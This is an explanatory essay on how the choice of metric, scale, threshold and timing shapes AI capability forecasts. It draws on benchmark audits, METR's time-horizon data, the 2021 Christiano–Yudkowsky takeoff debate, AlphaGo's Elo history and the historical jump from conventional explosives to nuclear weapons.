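# Choosing metrics for AI capability forecasts, and the risk of choosing them after the fact

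## From a measured trend to a forecast date

AI capability forecasting means trying to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Some forecasters survey researchers or run prediction markets. Others use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past values of a measured quantity and extending it to future dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count reliance on observable data as a strength of trend extrapolation. The method's weakness is that the forecast depends on which quantity someone measured, on the scale used, and on whether the forecaster chose the quantity before or after seeing how it behaved.

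The best-known example is a chart from METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI systems. It plots the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Between 2019 and 2025, that length doubled roughly every seven months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that AI systems would carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if the long-run trend continued, and by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend continued.

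### Seven steps, with an invented benchmark

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes the usual method, in which forecasters select an indicator, estimate its rate of change, and solve for the date at which it crosses a threshold. In full, the method has seven steps (target capability, metric, data series, scale, curve, threshold, date), and the forecaster makes a choice at each of the first six. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI systems. Suppose a benchmark called Labhand consists of 200 routine tasks from an AI research engineer's job.

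The target capability is what the forecaster wants to date, in this case AI's ability to automate AI research. The forecaster must still decide whether the date should mark the first such system inside a laboratory, its wide use, or its effect on the economy, three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The wording of the target matters a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Labhand forecaster chooses the date when a system that can do AI research without human help first exists in any laboratory.

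Nobody can measure that directly, so the forecaster needs a metric, which is a quantity with a stated rule for measuring it that stands in for the target. The metric here is the percentage of Labhand tasks that a system completes at the first attempt, with a program checking the result. A good part of research consists of deciding which experiment is worth running, and the metric misses this because no Labhand task covers it.

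Next, the forecaster builds a data series from the best score of any publicly released system each January, which gives 10% in 2024, 20% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. The series excludes unreleased systems and all scores from before 2024.

The forecaster next chooses a scale. The Labhand score has doubled each year, from 10% to 20% to 40%, but it cannot keep doubling because a percentage is a bounded metric, one with a ceiling. The forecaster therefore converts each score into odds, the ratio of solved tasks to unsolved ones (1:9, then 1:4, then 2:3), and takes the logarithm of the odds, which has no ceiling.

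To get the curve, the forecaster fits a straight line to the three log-odds by least squares. A straight line in log-odds means that the odds multiply by the same factor every year, here about 2.45.

The threshold is 90%, or odds of 9:1, and choosing it is the step with the least support from data. The three scores don't indicate whether a system that completes 90% of the chores could automate research, or whether even 99% would be too low.

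The line reaches 9:1 in December 2028, which is the forecast date. The results below use the same scores but change one choice at a time.

| Choice | Date |
|---|---|
| As described | December 2028 |
| Series starts in 2025 | August 2028 |
| Threshold of 80% | January 2028 |
| Straight line through the raw percentages | June 2029 |
| Straight line through the logarithms of the percentages | March 2027 |

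None of the rows is absurd, though the one that uses plain logarithms ignores the ceiling. Their dates span more than two years, even though every row uses the same target and metric.

Forecasters usually describe exponential growth by its doubling time, which in months equals 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, a doubling time of about 4.6 to 6 months.

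### Why series break off

Labhand will eventually saturate, meaning that the leading systems will all score in the nineties and evaluators will no longer be able to use it to tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the size of gap that noise alone would typically produce. If the result is $R$, their saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the top five scores bunch together. If the best system scored 92% on Labhand and the fifth 88%, the index would be about 0.88, which falls in their "high" band.

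Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks, 29 of which scored high or very high on their saturation index. They distinguish saturation, where the leading systems are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, from stagnation, where the systems are indistinguishable but stuck lower down. The index can't tell the two apart because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the 29 may well include some benchmarks on which systems have stagnated.

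Scores on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge across 57 subjects, rose and then levelled off, as benchmark scores usually do. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount. When scores bunch together like this, evaluators move to a harder test. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so forecasters cannot continue the trend line. METR built its chart largely to avoid this problem but has met a version of it. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

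### What goes into a score

It is natural to read a benchmark score as a property of the model, as weight is a property of a stone. Costa writes it instead as

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of model $m$ at time $t$. Everything else belongs to the measurement: the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$, the prompting $p$ (including the software around the model), the computing budget $r$, the grader $j$, and noise $\varepsilon$. The equation is a piece of bookkeeping that Costa does not fit to data, but other groups have measured how much several of its terms matter.

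The prompt itself now has little effect on scores in simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, varied the prompt and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test that small. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, switching scaffolds changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores can also depend on the programming interface used to access the model. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between two interfaces to its own model.

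The computing budget deserves more attention from forecasters than it gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models with budgets far above the usual limits. These budgets are measured in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, nearly doubling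 it added 0.3 points.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher performance at large budgets, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off sooner. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the newest models' progress and flatten the trend. An equal gain for every model would matter less to a forecaster, because it would shift the whole line without changing its slope. In the Labhand example, if a larger budget raised the 2026 score from 40% to 52% and left the earlier scores unchanged, the forecast date would move from December 2028 to December 2027.

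A change of test version can likewise change the slope of a trend line. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the first and second editions of its task set, and found that one doubling on the old edition corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). The sample is small, but a forecaster who combined the two editions into one series might see progress speed up at the switch when only the test had changed. Epoch AI avoids this problem by listing the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. Some benchmarks use a second AI model to grade answers, and replacing that model can also change the scores. Costa cites work in which this happened with an identical set of answers.

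When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most matched closely. Some did not. For example, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different settings. A series of scores should therefore use the same settings throughout, or at least come with a record of where they changed.

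### Accuracy, relevance and time of choice

People often conflate whether a metric is accurate, whether it tracks the target capability, and whether the forecaster chose it before the results were known. These questions have independent answers, and each problem needs its own remedy.

Accuracy is how closely the reported number matches the quantity that the measuring rule defines. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points to METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. Adding harder tasks would help, and METR (2026) narrowed its intervals for an earlier model by enlarging the task set.

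Adding more tasks of the same kind does not make a benchmark more relevant to real work. Lee's deeper worry is that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are self-contained and easy to check, while much real work is neither. METR partly agrees, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much cleaner than real economically valuable labour. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that extrapolations of the chart badly overstate what systems can do in practice. That argument is separate from doubts about the chart's numbers or the width of its error bars. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, likewise treats what the chart estimates and how useful it is as separate problems.

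The question of when a metric was chosen concerns the forecaster's conduct. Suppose the Labhand forecaster had looked at twenty benchmarks and kept Labhand because its points lay closest to a straight line. The scores would be just as accurate and the tasks just as relevant, but the neat line would be weaker evidence of a steady trend, since one benchmark in twenty may look neat by luck. Retrospective selection is choosing the metric, scale, threshold or time window after seeing the results. Pre-specification is writing down the metric, the data and the scoring rule beforehand. It does not settle the other two questions, whether the scores are accurate and whether the tasks are relevant. A forecaster could commit years ahead to tracking the chess ratings of computer programs, measure them accurately, and still learn very little about automated research.

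### Metrics in use in 2026

Forecasters currently draw on six main families of metric.

- Benchmark scores give the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right, as with MMLU.
- Capability indices combine results from many benchmarks into one score per system, as the Epoch AI Capabilities Index does so that comparisons can outlast any single benchmark.
- Time horizons give the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
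- Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into building a model.
- Economic measures put capability in money, such as METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same cost.
- Counts of milestones tally notable achievements, such as solved mathematical problems, from a list that may or may not predate them.

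Training compute is an input, so a forecaster who wants to use it to predict when a capability will arrive must first establish how compute relates to capability. That requires systems with both measurements, which are scarce. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 43 had a public estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

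## How measurability decides which trends get cited

That shortage is one reason Costa, who set out to forecast AI milestones, ended up auditing the data instead. Such gaps are common, because very few of the things AI systems do are ever charted over time. To chart one, somebody must be able to check whether the system succeeded, afford the measurement and repeat it for years. The test must not saturate in the meantime, and somebody must publish the results.

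Benchmarks need a way to check success, which excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement or only becomes clear years later, such as choosing a research direction or managing a team. Many of the tasks that remain are mathematics or code. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects the 231 benchmarks that 11 prominent developers featured when they announced new models in 2025. It classes ten of the 15 most popular as tests of mathematics, at least in part, and another three as tests of coding. The mathematics count is a little high because it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions all come from chemistry, physics and biology according to the paper's own breakdown.

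An answer key makes answers easy to check, but the key can be wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. Baack and colleagues found mentions of the test in announcements, and more than 60% of these mentions came after FutureHouse's report.

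Long tasks and most physical ones cost too much to measure. If each of the 200 Labhand tasks took an engineer a month, timing one person on each would take nearly 17 years of paid work before any AI system was tested. Physical tasks also need equipment. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that METR has concentrated on software engineering, and that nobody knows whether its trend extends to jobs that involve acting in the physical world or collecting data from it.

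Most benchmarks are never repeated often enough to form a trend. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. The most widely featured test, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the tenth most featured appeared in 24.5%. Almost three quarters of the benchmarks were at most about three years old. A single year of data cannot show how long each benchmark will last, but a forecaster who wants five years of comparable scores has few to choose from.

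If two percentage-scored tests start out equally hard, the one on which AI improves faster reaches its ceiling first and drops out of use. The percentage series that last a long time therefore over-represent skills on which progress was slow. A forecaster who wants a long record of fast progress has to use one of the few metrics without a ceiling, such as training compute or METR's time horizon.

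Finally, outsiders can cite a trend only if a developer or an evaluator chooses to release the data behind it. AI companies keep internal records of the tasks their systems attempt, and Costa accepts that these may be much denser than anything outsiders can use.

### Who writes the tests

Developers increasingly write benchmarks as well as choose which ones to feature. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmark authors in their dataset worked in industry, 39.0% in academia and less than 1% in government. For benchmarks from 2025, industry's share was 49.3% and academia's was 33.0%. Industry's share rose to 64.5% for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers featured. Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models, and just over half of those 36 were from 2025.

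A company has the most reason to build a test for a skill it hopes to sell. This doesn't make the test inaccurate, but it affects which skills are measured at all. The fastest growth in 2025 was in tests of "agentic" work, in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the dataset date from that year.

Developers also label tests inconsistently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding test, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of the release announcements. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a reasoning test, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Anyone who builds a "reasoning" trend from announcements may end up plotting coding scores.

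Baack and colleagues conclude that featured benchmarks now work less as standard measuring tools than as flexible ways to tell a story of progress. Their counts are better evidence that benchmark choice is fragmented than that marketing drives it. Developers sell different products and tests quickly stop being useful, so there would be some turnover even without marketing. The dataset contains no safety benchmarks, but it covers announcements and leaves out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests, so it doesn't show what developers test.

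### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa's audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 systems, of which 27 are closed (the developer keeps the trained model and sells access) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the model). The audit links them to 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, which are mostly releases and results, plus 20 others such as corrections to a test. Costa's counts of systems with a public compute estimate and systems with a METR 50% time horizon imply the following split.

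| Systems | Both | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The gaps in the data are not random. METR's figures in this sample all cover closed systems, and none of the closed systems released in 2026 has a compute estimate. The seven systems with both figures therefore all date from before 2026. If developers have since changed how they turn compute into ability, the line through those seven points will not reflect the change. Costa warns that treating the missing values as random would turn a pattern in what companies disclose into a statistical assumption.

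The results also come largely from one source, METR's time horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative events that Costa counts (73.2%). Of the 71, 62 are benchmark results, and the rest are mainly field experiments and estimates of physical inputs. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa summarises the concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all sources, which is 0.542 here. Its inverse, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would produce the same concentration, although 16 sources appear in the count.

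The 52 METR results are probably even less independent than this suggests. They appear to be two figures, the 50% and the 80% horizon, for each of 26 systems, and METR reads both figures off the same fitted curve. A flaw in the task set would affect all 52.

Costa assembled this sample alone and calls it an audit sample, not a census. It omits four known systems from before the cutoff. Costa also chose systems partly because they had the records needed to compare compute with capability, as measured by METR's horizons, so METR's 73% share partly reflects how the sample was chosen. The lack of overlap between systems with compute estimates and systems with METR horizons is a more reliable finding than the percentages, because adding more systems of the same two kinds would not create overlap unless METR began to measure open-weight models or somebody estimated compute for recent closed ones.

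### Whether old and new tests share a scale

Costa's figure of 1.2 new doublings per old doubling, between METR's two task sets, comes from a simple check. Take the systems that have scores on both versions and fit

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the scale, such as a logarithm. If $\beta$ equals 1, the new version only shifts every score by the same amount, and a forecaster can subtract the shift and join the two series. Any other value means that the new version also stretches or compresses the differences between systems.

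The slope for METR's two versions was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. Dropping each of the seven systems in turn moved it between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system accounts for the result. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with a confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months.

Costa ran the same check on six systems with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer choices per question instead of four. Here the answer depended on the scale:

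| Scale | Slope ($\beta$) |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (a similar S-shaped conversion) | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.984 |

For example, suppose a weaker system scores 70% on the old test and 50% on the new one, while a stronger system scores 85% and 71%. In raw percentages, the gap between them grows from 15 points on the old test to 21 on the new, a slope of 1.4. In logarithms, the slope is about 1.8, because the new scores start lower and the same number of points is a larger proportional gain. In log-odds, it is almost exactly 1, because log-odds give more weight to points gained near 100%, and the old scores are closer to 100%.

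The evidence is too thin to conclude that log-odds is the right scale and that the two tests agree on it. With six or seven systems, the check would reliably detect only a slope that differed from 1 by at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems for the METR comparison and 23 for the MMLU one, assuming similar noise and spread. MMLU-Pro also has different questions from MMLU, with more weight on reasoning, so a slope near 1 would not prove that the two measure the same ability. Costa acknowledges that the method behind the METR estimate treats the old scores as exact. Random error in those scores tends to pull a fitted slope towards zero, so the true stretch may be larger than 1.2.

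### Checkable work is also easier to train on

Benchmarks tend to use verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success somebody can check quickly and easily, often with a program. Developers can use the same kind of program in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training procedure makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works very well for software with automated tests and mathematics problems with known answers, but not for a five-year business plan.

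Easy checking creates a feedback loop. It provides both a benchmark and a training signal, and a popular benchmark attracts effort that raises the score. Baack and colleagues describe a mild form, in which developers tune models to a known style of test, and a severe form, in which the test questions end up in the training data. Even without contamination, measured ability could grow faster than general ability, because developers can train models hardest on the tasks they can measure.

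If unmeasured skills always trail measured ones by a year, a forecast based on the measured ones will be a year too early, but if they improve at half the rate, the error will keep growing. For example, suppose both start at the same level, and measured ability doubles every seven months while unmeasured ability doubles every 14. After 28 months, measured ability will have grown sixteenfold and unmeasured ability fourfold.

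The evidence on this is mostly indirect. McFadyen and colleagues' result on Humanity's Last Exam fits the loop: extra compute helped models nearly twice as much when they learned whether each answer was right. The result concerns models in use, not in training, but it shows how valuable a reliable checker is. On the other hand, *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers whether AI systems will have to run experiments or act in the world to keep improving, which would slow their progress. As of November 2025, no slowdown had appeared even though models were doing more agentic work, and METR's trend had if anything become steeper.

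That observation is stronger evidence against a general slowdown than against the feedback loop. METR's tasks are mostly easy to check, so the loop would produce a steeper METR trend. A proper test would follow the same models over several years on checkable and uncheckable work within one field and compare the two slopes. Companies' internal task records and the METR tasks that people grade by judgement come closer to this than any standard benchmark.

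### Whether heavily optimised metrics improve smoothly

The best defence of measured trends came out of a debate in late 2021 between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps were quite possible. Proponents of this defence concede that forecasters mostly see the metrics that people are working hard to improve, but consider this an advantage. One commenter on the debate argued that the more effort people put into a metric, the more a forecaster can rely on its trend line staying straight, as long as the effort also stays on trend.

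The reasoning is that when many teams compete to raise a number, they have already made the easy gains, so each new idea adds only a little to a large total. On a neglected metric, the first serious attempt can make all the easy gains at once, so the trend line jumps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tested the idea on EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Its typical score was about 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view. He wanted a better measure of the jump, such as how many frames older systems would need to match EfficientZero's score. One outside estimate was that they would need about four times as many.

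Christiano replied that the likelihood of a fourfold gain in a year depends on how fast earlier progress was, how many people had worked on the problem, and how directly they had aimed at this metric. Christiano roughly guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains. Few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play, and MuZero, the DeepMind system that EfficientZero built on, had not been designed for it, so a jump was not very surprising. If DeepMind had made a serious effort in 2020 and failed, Christiano would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

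These conditions make the argument more precise but harder to test, because researchers rarely publish how much effort went into a metric, and it is easy to decide after a jump that the area must have been neglected. Richard Ngo, another participant, asked why DeepMind had put so much work into Atari if the games were not an interesting benchmark. Christiano answered that the games pose many different problems, and that learning to play a game absurdly quickly was among the less interesting ones. This is plausible, but nobody had written it down before EfficientZero appeared.

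Yudkowsky also pointed out that the argument assumes the research that leads to world-changing AI is already in the crowded mainstream, because a neglected area could produce a leap. Christiano agreed that something like this assumption was essential, and said that a big application arising from clever insights in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

In 2021 Christiano estimated that language modelling was three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. Developers have since invested heavily in it, so coding and mathematics scores now meet the condition of heavy effort far better than Atari scores did. The argument therefore gives decent support to a forecast that next year's score on a popular, unsaturated benchmark will be close to trend. It gives much weaker support to inferring the target capability from that score. Developers may work just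 as hard on skills that nobody measures, but outsiders can't see whether those skills improve smoothly.

### The Phillips curve as a counterexample

Another participant in the online discussion offered a warning from economics. The Phillips curve, which economists fitted to past data, shows that inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is lower. If this relation were a stable law, a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the relation held only in the short run, and the magazine National Review notes that they did so before the evidence was clear. They reasoned that people come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, after which unemployment rises again. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

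The curve described the data well while expectations were stable, but failed when they changed. Benchmark trends could fail in the same way if they depend on a background condition that has not changed yet. Growth in spending on compute is an obvious candidate.

The commenter who had put forward the smooth-trend argument admitted to not knowing the case well, and asked whether the Phillips curve had been a metric that people were trying to optimise. The curve is a relation between two quantities, and the argument about optimisation does not cover relations. That is a fair defence of a single trend line, and the argument's condition that effort stays on trend already allows for a change in spending.

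But a capability forecast nearly always contains a relation as well, such as the link from compute to capability, which in Costa's sample rests on seven systems, or the link from a benchmark score to the ability to automate research. These links can weaken just as the Phillips relation did once people expected inflation. A score that predicted usefulness when nobody was training for it may predict much less once developers aim at it. The Phillips example is therefore a stronger objection to the final step of a forecast, from metric to target, than to the extrapolated line.

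Friedman and Phelps saw that the Phillips curve could fail before it did, because they asked what it depended on and realized that inflation expectations could change. A forecaster can do the same by identifying the conditions behind a trend, such as growing budgets or the supply of tasks with automatic checkers, and tracking them along with the score.

### Technologies that left long records

Believers in gradual progress also appeal to history. In the 2021 debate, Christiano compared AI to computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, solar panels and genome sequencing, all of which improved over many years without one overwhelming jump. But measurability also affects which old technologies get cited. A price or performance series covering decades exists mainly because a product sold for decades and somebody thought the data worth recording, whereas a battery design that stalled in its third year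 leaves at most three data points.

Suppose 30 of 100 new technologies improve steadily for 20 years and the other 70 stall within five. An archive that accepts only 20-year records will contain only the 30 successes, and a historian who consults it will conclude that new technologies always keep improving. In fact, a new technology had only a 30% chance of doing so. The historian would be right about a technology that had already improved for ten years, because the 70 failures all stalled within five. The bias is therefore worse for forecasts about a new technique or a two-year-old benchmark than for forecasts about computing hardware.

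The bias's effect on estimates of sudden jumps is less clear. Nuclear weapons are famous because they were a leap, so dramatic cases may be over-represented in people's memories. But a commercial data series often begins only once a product is good enough to sell, so it misses any leap that made the product good enough. Historical records could therefore overstate or understate how often progress leaps, though they do understate how often it stalls.

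## The dispute over whether smooth trends are found in hindsight

Even when a long record exists, someone has to choose which quantity to plot. Yudkowsky suspected that believers in gradual progress often choose only after seeing which quantity happened to rise smoothly.

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Christiano in an online chat, later published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). They discussed an essay in which Christiano had predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that already transforms the economy. Yudkowsky expected output to grow at its usual rate until an AI crossed some critical threshold, by which time economic statistics would hardly matter. Neither ruled out the other's scenario. Christiano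 gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky accepted that a sudden breakthrough would have precursors, but thought that people could always find them afterwards. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, added only a little to existing AI techniques, so a history of the techniques would look gradual, but he said that a graph of playing strength would not. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Once researchers identify the right scale, they can draw a line of constant growth through both years, but nobody could have used that line as a warning before knowing the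 scale.

Christiano asked whether they could at least compare AI in 2021 with AI in 2022 and call the difference a rate of progress. Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested plotting how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at fixed spending. For Go, he would plot Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, against time or research spending.

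Progress can look smooth when plotted against research spending but jump when plotted against time. Suppose each doubling of spending adds 200 Elo points, and spending doubles every year until a rich laboratory arrives and multiplies it by eight in one year. The points still lie on a straight line when plotted against doublings of spending, but the plot against time shows a gain of 600 that year instead of 200. Yudkowsky anticipated this defence of AlphaGo, and Christiano confirmed that it was roughly his view. On this view, Go performance jumped because few people had spent much on it, whereas the technologies that matter for powerful AI will attract enormous investment beforehand. The position is coherent, but using a spending trend to predict when a capability will arrive also requires a forecast of spending.

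### AlphaGo in stones and Elo points

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Go players express differences in strength as handicap stones, the number of extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. The higher amateur ranks, called dan, lie roughly one stone apart. An Elo rating is a number calculated from game results. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the wins is

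$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points therefore predicts about 76% of the wins, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

Later that month the two resumed their discussion, joined by Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster. Christiano first measured progress in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best had reached fourth or fifth amateur dan by 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. He concluded that reaching the level of the best humans was not much of a jump. DeepMind's later AlphaZero was about another eight stones stronger, which he thought put it five or six years ahead of schedule.

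Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a unit for measuring progress in Go. He said Elo was the obvious metric and wondered what a graph of chess progress would look like in pawn handicaps. He suggested that if people had gone back and recalculated the Go results in stones, they might have searched until they found "a hindsightful metric that made things look predictable again". He also had doubts about the rank of the 2012 programs, which might have depended on narrow test conditions.

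Christiano replied that his "stone" was just a name for a fixed number of Elo points, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano added that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. Then he redid the calculation with DeepMind's conversion rate of 230 Elo points per stone.

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's lead over the best 2012 programs | 12–13 stones | 3,200 points |
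| Earlier rate of progress | 1 stone a year | 200 points a year |
| Lead in years of progress | 12–13 | 16 |
| After subtracting the five years that had passed | 7–8 (Christiano said 7–10) | 11 |
| Deduction for more computing power | about 3 years | at least 2 years |
| Years ahead of schedule | 5–6 | 7–9, then about 10 |

The revised range also accounts for Christiano's belief that a system's games against itself exaggerate Elo differences at the top. He and Yudkowsky had agreed in the first chat that Elo becomes unreliable far above human level. Christiano later raised his overall best guess to ten years, and admitted that this was a lot bigger than five.

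The change of unit contributed little to this by itself. At 230 points per stone, 3,200 points is about 14 stones, only slightly more than the first count. The change in the assumed rate of progress mattered more, because one stone a year would have been 230 points a year and Christiano now used 200. The smaller deduction for computing power added another year. All three original approximations had made AlphaZero look less surprising, which favoured Christiano's view. Nothing suggests that he chose them for that reason, and he corrected them himself about two and a half hours later. But an honest forecaster who already knows the result can make an error of several years this way, even without choosing a metric to suit a conclusion.

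The graph's date is good evidence that the metric wasn't invented afterwards, but it doesn't show that the trend predicted AlphaGo. A forecast also requires the distance from the 2012 programs to the best human players, which Christiano estimated in 2021. He put the AlphaGo that beat Fan within one or two stones of the best humans, so the 2012 programs had been five to seven stones short. At a stone a year, they would have caught up between 2017 and 2019, not long after AlphaGo did. But Nick Bostrom had used nearly the same trend in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, or around 2024. The two calculations use the same metric and rate, but their results differ by five years or more because their thresholds differ. When AlphaGo's victory over Fan became public in January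 2016, Yudkowsky described it as at least a decade ahead of trend, which is closer to what Bostrom's forecast implied.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record at the time as expecting AlphaGo to win because it was on trend. Christiano said that an earlier paper had made the result easy to predict, and offered to search his old comments. A dated forecast would have been better evidence than either man's memory, so the two spent much of the conversation trying to agree on bets about the future.

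Yudkowsky's own evidence also rested on memory. He recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. After the log appeared, a reader checked two public forecasting platforms and found that on the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open had given AlphaGo a 65% chance and Metaculus 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only superforecasters, and that neither platform was restricted to them. He pointed to one forecaster's comment as an example, but warned that he might be wrong to remember reading it. He had bet his own money on the match and was surprised that he could have misremembered it so badly.

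The reader's figures weaken the claim that the victory over Lee astonished informed people. But the win over Fan was already public by then, so the figures don't show that people had expected AlphaGo all along. How surprising an event was depends on whose forecasts you use and from which month, so critics of smooth trends can choose a convenient measure of surprise, just as defenders can choose a convenient measure of progress.

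### Nuclear weapons and Moravec's two dates

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden technology was the atomic bomb. He expected that someone could make even the bomb look like business as usual by graphing destruction per unit of the whole arms industry's spending instead of destruction per bomb. Christiano conceded that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other technology. But he pointed out that the Manhattan Project had taken years and tens of billions of dollars, and he thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more before the bomb gave significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar.

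Researchers had already compared two such graphs by then. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies that the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020, measures the power of explosives relative to their weight and to their cost. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), conventional explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts found no clear progress relative to cost, though its evidence there is weak.

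Both graphs are legitimate. An air force whose planes can carry only a few tonnes cares about power per weight, and a finance ministry cares about cost. A forecaster who wanted to know whether one plane could destroy a city would have gone badly wrong using the cost graph, even though it was smooth. The choice between the graphs should depend on what the forecast is for, which forecasters can decide before anyone has seen either curve.

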